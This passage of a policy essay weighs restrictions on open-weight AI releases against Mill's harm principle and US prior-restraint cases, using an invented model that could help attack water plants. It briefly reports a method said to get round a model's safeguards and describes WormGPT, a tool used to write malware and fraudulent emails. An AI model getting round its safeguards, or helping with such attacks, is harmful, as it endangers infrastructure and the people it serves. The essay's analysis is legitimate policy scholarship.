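A release can also prevent attacks, and marginal risk should account for this. Suppose, in the invented example, that water companies use C to find and repair enough weaknesses to bring each attacker's chance of success back down to 1 in 5,000. The marginal risk is then zero. If they repair more than that, the marginal risk is negative, meaning that releasing C makes the plants safer.

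Stout argues that defenders need open models because a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices. Tse and colleagues add that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines. A water company, for example, might have good reason not to send a list of its weaknesses to someone else's server.

David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's post, has warned that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable enough. The laboratory could reduce attackers' early advantage by giving C to water companies first, as Z.AI did with its security partners.

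Marginal risk leaves out benefits other than preventing harm. Open weights let researchers with little money build on existing models and let people adapt them to languages that commercial developers neglect. Anyone deciding whether to restrict a release has to weigh these benefits separately. They are considerable for a general-purpose model but probably small for C.

### The argument that a rival will publish anyway

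Stout also argues that attempts to control weights will mostly fail, because weights cost almost nothing to copy and are already all over the world. A developer can similarly argue that if it holds back its own release, a rival will soon publish something just as good.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, cite an October 2025 estimate that open models are often only about three months behind closed ones. This only partly supports the argument, because the estimate covers models in general and the argument depends on how soon someone else would publish a model that could do what C does.

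Suppose, in the invented example, that no model equal to C is public yet but a rival will release one in six months. If the laboratory withholds C, the attackers have a capable model for only half the year, and the chance of a successful attack during the year is about 5.8%. If the laboratory publishes C now, the chance is 9.5%. The marginal risk is 3.7 percentage points, about half of what it was without the rival. The water companies could also use those six months to make their repairs.

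The argument can also become circular. Two laboratories might each publish because they expect the other to. Each can then truthfully say that its own release made little difference, but if both had held back, the chance of an attack would have stayed at 2%. The laboratories therefore have a reason to talk before either publishes.

### What the developer has to know

A knife manufacturer can foresee that somebody will be stabbed with one of its knives, but that doesn't mean it instigates the stabbing. Similarly, foreseeing that some unknown person will misuse a model does not alone make a developer like the man with the placard, who can see the people he is addressing and what they are about to do.

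Suppose the laboratory's tests show that C can shut down a particular kind of plant. The laboratory then learns from an online forum that a group is waiting for C and plans to use it to attack one of those plants next week. If the laboratory posts the weights anyway, it does so knowing what C can do, who intends to misuse it, and when. That comes close to the mob case, although the laboratory hasn't urged the group to do anything.

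Without such a warning, the laboratory is more like someone who leaves a crate of firebombs in a public square. He may be almost certain that somebody will use one, but he doesn't know who and hasn't encouraged it. He is reckless rather than an instigator, so the reason to stop him comes from the harm principle.

A rule that held developers responsible only for what they knew would reward those who never tested their models. Tse and colleagues consider worst-case testing a necessary step before an open-weight release. It would be fairer to judge a developer by what reasonable tests would have shown, whether or not it ran them.

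A developer that hosts its model, sees a customer using it to attack a plant, and leaves the account open is like the newsboy who notices the mob's torches and keeps shouting. A laboratory that publishes weights won't see such an attack, but it chose a form of release that would keep it from seeing one.

American law generally requires more than knowledge for liability. The *Rice* judges relied on the publisher's concession that it had intended to help murderers. In *MGM Studios v. Grokster* (2005), a copyright case about file-sharing software, the Supreme Court said that knowing about users' infringement was not enough to make the software's distributors liable. But they could be liable because they had promoted infringement, partly by trying to attract former users of Napster, a service that had already lost a copyright case.

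### Advertising a model as unrestricted

"Unrestricted" could mean that a model's licence allows commercial use, that the model discusses political subjects that others avoid, or that it never refuses a request. The first two meanings are innocent. Even someone who uses the word in the third sense isn't urging anyone to commit a crime, and a novelist or a security tester might want such a model.

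The word can still count against a developer. If it means that the model never refuses, it shows that the developer knew the safeguards were missing. It may also attract people whose requests other models have refused, so the audience includes more would-be attackers. That makes harm more likely, but it doesn't make the advertisement an instigation.

Advertising C on a criminal forum as a model that "will get you into any water plant in the country" is much closer to instigation, because it recommends misuse to people who are likely to attempt it. If the advertisement also named a plant, Mill would have good reason to treat it as urging a particular harmful act. A court might see the advertisement as evidence of intent, although *Grokster* was a civil copyright case and doesn't settle how judges would treat attacks on water plants.

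In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill says that people must be free to advise others to do anything they are permitted to do. He finds the question doubtful only when the "instigator" "derives a personal benefit from his advice" by making a living from something that society considers an evil, as the keeper of a gambling house does. Mill was discussing conduct that mainly affects the people who choose it, so someone who makes money by encouraging attacks on other people has a much weaker claim to be left alone.

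The person who advertises a model for crime may not be the one who first released it. Nobel and colleagues describe WormGPT, a tool based on the open model GPT-J that criminals use to write malicious software and convincing fraudulent emails. If somebody altered C and sold it to criminals as a weapon, that person would be much closer to Mill's instigator than the laboratory would be. The laboratory could still be at fault if it should have expected this, but its accusers would have to rely on the danger of the release, because the laboratory had urged nobody to attack anything.

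## Stopping a release in advance and punishing it afterwards

Mill would punish the man with the placard after he has handed it out, but most proposals for controlling AI releases would have officials decide before anyone can download the model. Those officials would have to predict what strangers will do with it, without the evidence of actual use that a jury would have afterwards.

### Mill on preventing crime

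In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill accepts that governments may take precautions against crime. But he thinks this preventive function is "far more liable to be abused, to the prejudice of liberty" than punishment. Almost anything people are free to do makes some crime easier (selling ladders helps burglars, for example), so an official can truthfully describe almost any restriction as crime prevention.

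Mill lets the authorities intervene when they see somebody "evidently preparing to commit a crime". A constable could presumably take the placard from a man on his way to join the mob. Requiring everyone in London to submit their placards for approval a week ahead would be very different, because the officials couldn't tell which ones would end up outside a dealer's house.

Mill's rules for selling poisons come closer to the problem of AI models. He would let the government ban poison if people bought it only to commit murder, but they also buy it for useful purposes. He therefore suggests a warning label and a register in which the seller records each buyer's name, address, purchase and stated purpose. The register makes a poisoner easier to catch, though it doesn't stop him. Mill objects to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poison expensive and sometimes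 unobtainable for people with a lawful use.

A company that hosts a model can keep a similar register. A laboratory that publishes weights could ask people to register before downloading them, but anyone who downloaded the weights could pass them on. Mill's main alternative to a ban therefore wouldn't work well for release C.

### When punishment comes too late

Punishing the speaker won't rebuild the corn dealer's house, but it may deter others, and one mob can do only limited damage. Punishment works less well when nobody can undo the act and the damage could exceed what the culprit could pay.

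Suppose a company worth $50 billion is considering a release with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, perhaps by helping someone start a pandemic. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $50 million, or 1/200 of that. If it hopes to earn $100 million from the release, it has a financial reason to go ahead even if the law makes it liable for all the harm it causes. A group of volunteers with no assets has even less to lose from a lawsuit.

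This is a strong reason to act in advance against releases that could cause a catastrophe, but a weaker reason to do so against C, since a large company could probably pay for the damage from an attack on one water plant.

The calculation also relies on somebody's estimate of the 1 in 1,000 chance. If officials allow a dangerous release, everyone may find out, but if they block a harmless one, nobody can observe that it was harmless, and the people who would have benefited may not know what they missed. Officials who expect blame only for allowing dangerous releases will tend to block too much.

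A legislature can also forbid a release without requiring anyone to seek permission. New Jersey's gun-file law does this by making distribution a crime. Such a law discourages people in advance, but someone who thinks it unconstitutional can publish anyway and challenge it at trial. American lawyers generally don't call such a law a prior restraint, because they reserve the term for licences and court orders.

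### The presumption against prior restraint

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let judges close a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. Jay Near's Minneapolis paper had accused officials of protecting gangsters, in articles full of antisemitic abuse. The officials could still sue him for libel, but the state couldn't silence him in advance. Mark and Scher quote the Court's view that preventing such advance restraints on publication was the "chief purpose" of the constitutional guarantee. The Court allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping a newspaper from printing troop ships' sailing dates in wartime.

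In 1971, *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government obtained temporary court orders against the *Times* and *The Washington Post*, but the Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by 6 votes to 3. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he couldn't say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

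Mark and Scher present Stewart's words as the test the government must pass. Those words come from a concurring opinion that only one other justice joined. In its short opinion, the Court held only that the government hadn't met its heavy burden. A future court could adopt a somewhat easier test, though it would still start from a strong presumption against the government.

Prosecution and prior restraint can both silence someone, but a court order not to publish does so more completely. A publisher who fears prosecution can publish and then argue that the law is invalid, but one who disobeys an injunction can usually be jailed for contempt even if a higher court later finds the injunction violated the First Amendment. Licensing, another form of prior restraint, also makes it easy for officials to block publication, because refusing an application takes much less work than convincing a jury.

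The Pentagon Papers case also supports Mill's suspicion of prevention. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the case for the government, wrote in 1989 that he had never seen any trace of a threat to national security from the publication. He and his colleagues had access to far more secret information than the newspapers' lawyers but still greatly overestimated the danger.

### The hydrogen-bomb article

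In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist and former Air Force pilot with little scientific training, had figured out roughly how the bomb worked by reading public sources, touring weapons plants and interviewing people who knew about them. *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish his article as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Morland and his editors wanted to show that government secrecy did little to stop other countries from learning the design and mostly kept Americans out of the debate about nuclear weapons.

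The editors asked the Department of Energy to check the article's accuracy. Officials replied that it contained secret information and offered to rewrite it without the sensitive parts. The magazine refused, and in March the government sued in *United States v. Progressive*. Morland had never held a security clearance, but the Atomic Energy Act applied anyway. It treats information about nuclear weapon design as "born secret", meaning the law restricts it from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out from library books.

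Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order and then, on 26 March, an injunction. He accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide and that building a hydrogen bomb takes the resources of a country, but he thought the article might help a medium-sized nation build one sooner. He didn't believe the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He also thought that wrongly allowing publication would be the worse mistake, because it could lead to a nuclear war that left nobody with any rights, whereas wrongly stopping it would seriously infringe the magazine's rights.

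Warren thought the case met Stewart's test, but his findings don't really support that. He found that the article might speed up some country's bomb programme, while the test requires that publication will surely do direct and immediate damage. In comparing the possible mistakes, he also gave nearly all the weight to how bad the worst outcome would be and very little to how likely it was. Someone can imagine a path from many AI papers to a catastrophe, so a judge who reasoned this way could stop almost any of them.

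The secret came out anyway while the magazine was appealing. A researcher found a government report containing similar information on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. Officials said it had been declassified by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, then wrote his own account of the bomb in a long letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A small Madison paper, the *Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

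The appeals court heard the arguments but never ruled. According to Mark and Scher, this is still the only case to test the born-secret rule directly against the First Amendment, and the Supreme Court has never considered the question. Warren's opinion therefore shows that a judge may stop a publication to prevent a catastrophe, but it binds no other court.

Release B, the paper on breaking into water plants, resembles Morland's article because other people could work out the method for themselves. An injunction against the laboratory wouldn't stop them, and the publicity might encourage them to try. But nobody can work out the trillion weights in Release C from public information, so an order against the one laboratory that holds the file could work better than the order against *The Progressive* did, unless someone stole the file or trained an equivalent model. The order would have to come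 before the release, because it would be useless afterwards.

### Classifying AI research

Mark and Scher consider whether the Atomic Energy Act could serve as a model for keeping dangerous AI research secret. Congress passed the Act in 1946. Its secrecy rules cover information about the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material, and its use to generate energy. They apply to universities and private companies as well as to the government. A 1954 revision let industry see some of the information and told officials to declassify anything they could publish without "undue risk". An AI version would let agencies classify certain methods as soon as someone discovered them, and researchers could publish them once officials decided that doing so was safe.

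No agency has the authority to do this now, so Congress would have to pass a law. Mark and Scher point out that classifying a paper doesn't restrain anyone until the government enforces the classification, since the Pentagon Papers were classified all along. But if the government went to court to stop a researcher, it would face the same presumption as in those cases. In the nuclear cases, it could point to what atomic bombs had done. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had seen comparable destruction from AI, and they doubted that speculative risks would be enough to overcome the presumption. Attackers have since used AI much more, as the NCSC reported, but the harm is still far less than that of a nuclear explosion.

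Enforcement would also be difficult, because prosecuting somebody for a leak can reveal more secrets at trial. Officials therefore often deal with leaks quietly. A person who learns how a nuclear weapon works still needs materials that are very hard to obtain, whereas somebody who learns a new AI method may already own a suitable computer. This makes secrecy more valuable for AI but also harder to maintain.

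The wide range of uses for AI research is probably a bigger problem for this plan than Mark and Scher suggest. A hydrogen bomb's design has hardly any use except building hydrogen bombs, but a cheaper way of training models helps people build translation software and drug-discovery tools as well as dangerous models. A law that made such methods born secret would restrict a large part of computer science and be a good example of the abuse Mill feared.

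A law limited to working methods for attacking water plants would be much narrower, but the government would still struggle to stop release B under Stewart's test, because somebody would have to read the paper and adapt the method before any harm occurred, and the plants could make repairs in the meantime. The government might do better to ask the laboratory to wait, as the Microsoft-led team did with its DNA-screening results.

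A note in a revised version of Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes the analysis as a starting point for future work. That description seems right, particularly for research classification, where almost all the precedent comes from one unfinished case about one kind of weapon.

### Licences for model weights

Mark and Scher think licensing model releases would be easier to defend than classifying research. A licence requirement can still be a prior restraint, but courts accept some such requirements if applicants have enough protection against officials.

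The standard example comes from the cinema. Ronald Freedman, who managed a theatre in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that they would have approved it, but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because an exhibitor whose film the censors refused had to start the legal challenge himself, with no assurance of a quick decision. The Court said that a state may require people to submit films in advance only under these conditions:

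- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either approve the film or go to court to stop it.
- The court must decide promptly, and any restraint in the meantime must be brief and only preserve the existing situation.
- The censor must prove that the First Amendment doesn't protect the film.

Under later cases, the law must also give officials clear standards for refusing a licence. The export rules in *Bernstein* had almost none of these protections.

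Suppose Congress applied these conditions to open-weight releases and gave a testing agency 30 days and a judge another 30. If the laboratory submitted C on 1 March, the agency would have to approve it or sue by 31 March, and the judge would have to rule by 30 April. The agency would need to show that C could do serious damage and that lesser precautions wouldn't be enough.

Deadlines are riskier for weights than for films. If a censor misses the deadline for a film, a court can still order the exhibitor to stop showing it a week later. If the agency misses the deadline for C and the laboratory publishes it, nobody can get the copies back. Congress could give the agency more time for the most capable models, but a long enough delay would amount to a ban.

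Ordinary administrative procedure could also delay regulation. An agency that wants to send developers a standard questionnaire may first need approval from the White House budget office. Mark and Scher say that approval can take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from the approval requirement and several others, so that its rules don't fall behind the models.

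It is unclear whether the Constitution requires the *Freedman* safeguards for weights. It doesn't if weights aren't speech, and it may not even if they are. The Supreme Court held in 2002 that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without those safeguards, because the rule had nothing to do with what anyone wanted to say. The Lawfare article on SB 1047 argues that limits on releasing weights are similar, since they target what the weights do.

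Mark and Scher are less sure. If a safety test checks whether a language model will explain how to make a biological weapon, a judge might decide that the test regulates the content of text and apply strict scrutiny. They think the government could still win, and they rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups without requiring proof that the groups in the case were about to attack the United States. The comparison is imperfect because that ban applied only to people who knew whom they were helping.

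Vagle argues that any system for licensing weights should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Mark and Scher similarly advise legislators to assume a high level of protection. This is sensible, because a law without safeguards depends entirely on judges agreeing that weights aren't speech. The government defended its licensing system on a similar basis in *Bernstein* and lost in the trial court. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, also thinks recent Supreme Court rulings leave little room for federal regulation of open weights.

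There is a good reason to include the safeguards even if a court would never require them. Mill worried about prevention because officials can easily misuse it, and they can misuse power over tools as well as over opinions. Deadlines and court review make it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike by delaying a decision on its application. The drawbacks are that the government may sometimes have to reveal sensitive evidence to a judge, and that it will lose some cases where the danger is real but hard to prove.

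Licensing also need not apply to every model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, proposes a tiered system in which a rigorous risk assessment determines how openly a developer may release a model. Under such a system, a small spelling-correction model could go straight online, while C would need a full review.

### Export controls on closed models

The United States has used export law to control models, but mostly closed ones. In January 2025, the Biden administration published a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It exempted open weights and closed models weaker than the best open one. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer but not to publish them.

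The exemption was understandable, because export law generally does not restrict published information and controlling a model makes little sense if foreigners can download a better one. But the rule did not restrict the releases that are hardest to reverse. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

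The June 2026 controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 came with much less warning. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a way to get round Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws, something other public models could also do. The order covered foreign citizens inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described it as the first known use of export control powers of this kind.

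Late in June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Anthropic agreed to let federal reviewers test its most advanced models before release, and to work with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways round a model's safeguards.

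The directive would fail nearly every part of the *Freedman* test. The government published no standard for when a model was too dangerous, set no deadline for deciding whether to lift the controls, and didn't have to prove anything to a judge first. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because it was arbitrary and came after the model was already in use. The company's existing dispute with the Pentagon made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about the model or wanted to punish its maker.

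No court decided whether the controls violated the First Amendment. The controls restricted access to a model that was already available, so they weren't a typical ban on publication. The EFF thought they raised the same concerns as the old encryption rules, but it accepted that the cybersecurity risks of advanced AI might justify limited regulation if the rules were rational and evenhanded.

The episode also shows an advantage of hosted models. The government could act on weak evidence and later change its mind, and Anthropic could switch the models back on. Losing access hurt customers, but only for 18 days. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the same letter would have had almost no effect.

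### The dispute after Kimi K3

Two weeks after the controls ended, China's Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent responded that the government could impose sanctions on foreign developers who stole from American companies. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distillation, or training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) doubted the accusation because Fable 5 had been available for such a short time.

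Even if the accusation was true, it had little to do with the weights being open. Stout noted that, by the government's own account, the misconduct was fraudulent access to American models and the use of smuggled chips. A Chinese company could do both without releasing its weights.

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia and 24 other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The copy published by Microsoft says targeted rules should deal with unlawful copying from closed models. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, but Anthropic didn't.

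Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights. It wanted the government to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and to act against large-scale distillation and the sale of powerful chips to authoritarian countries. Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he worried that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

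Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that Nvidia benefits from every new model that needs its chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so free competitors threaten its business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was among critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out rivals. These interests are a reason to check both arguments carefully, but they don't show that either is wrong.

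Techdirt argued that Anthropic wanted to ban everything that made open models good, and predicted that American restrictions would push developers to build the next generation of software on foreign models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objected to bills in Congress that would make it a crime to upload, or even download, some open models without permission.

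The same test could be much harsher on an open model than on a closed one, though Amodei's proposal isn't a ban. If a hosted model fails the test, its developer can add filters and watch for misuse. The developer of an open model can't rely on either, so it may have to remove the dangerous ability from the weights or give up the release. This difference seems legitimate, though supporters of open models may call it unfair, because only the hosted model's developer can still respond to misuse after release.

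American law also can't recall K3. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether a ban on open weights could be implemented. A ban on downloading K3 in the United States would mostly affect people who obey the law, and attackers elsewhere would keep their copies. The government faced the same problem after the *Press Connection* printed Hansen's letter. This is a good argument against trying to suppress a model that is already public, but not against reviewing C while only one American laboratory has it.

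The administration has since set up a voluntary safety review for new models, but Tech Policy Press reported in August that it apparently excludes open weights, partly because of the campaign by Nvidia and its allies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the government still hadn't published the framework.

If the reason to act in advance is that some releases can't be reversed, this exemption is backwards, because the government reviews models that a company could switch off and exempts open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. A defender of open weights could rightly reply that a secret framework is a terrible way to decide what people may publish, but that is a reason to publish the framework and add safeguards, rather than to review only closed models.

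### Imminent catastrophe and the mob

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would meet Anthropic's main complaints about the June directive, because officials would have to present evidence to a judge under a known standard. Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

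The word "imminent" makes the standard sound like Mill's mob case, but the two have less in common than that suggests.

| | Mill's mob | Stewart's test for publications | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state does | Punishes the speaker | Stops the publication | Blocks the model |
| How near the harm must be | The mob is at the door | Direct and immediate | Imminent |
| How large it must be | One burned house is enough | Irreparable damage to the nation or its people | Catastrophic |
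| Must anyone urge the harm? | Yes | No | No |

The draft bill requires a greater harm than Mill does. That makes sense for a power to act in advance, which Mill thought more open to abuse than punishment afterwards. But an attack on a single water plant could make a town ill without being a catastrophe, so the government might be unable to block C. Congress could still make releasing such a model a crime, or make the laboratory pay for the damage. These remedies are more useful when the harm is small enough for someone to pay for.

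Imminence is harder to apply to an open-weight release. A mob at the door may attack within minutes, so a constable who waits will be too late. With an open-weight release, the last chance to prevent the harm is before the laboratory posts the file, but the harm may come a year later, after somebody has found the model, removed its safeguards and made a plan. If the harm itself must be imminent, a judge would have to allow the release of a model that was likely to help cause a pandemic next year, and by the time the pandemic was imminent, the model would already have been released.

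Volokh's objection to an imminence test for instructions also applies here. The delay before the harm matters only if someone could use that time to prevent it, for example by repairing the water plants or producing a vaccine.

Under a better standard, the government would have to prove to a judge that the release is about to happen, that a catastrophe is likely to follow, and that no one could prevent it after the release. The developer of a hosted model could often prevent the catastrophe by switching the model off, so officials would usually have to wait for stronger evidence. They could act earlier against an open-weight model, but they would still need more evidence than Warren had when he stopped *The Progressive*, because a frightening possibility wouldn't be enough.
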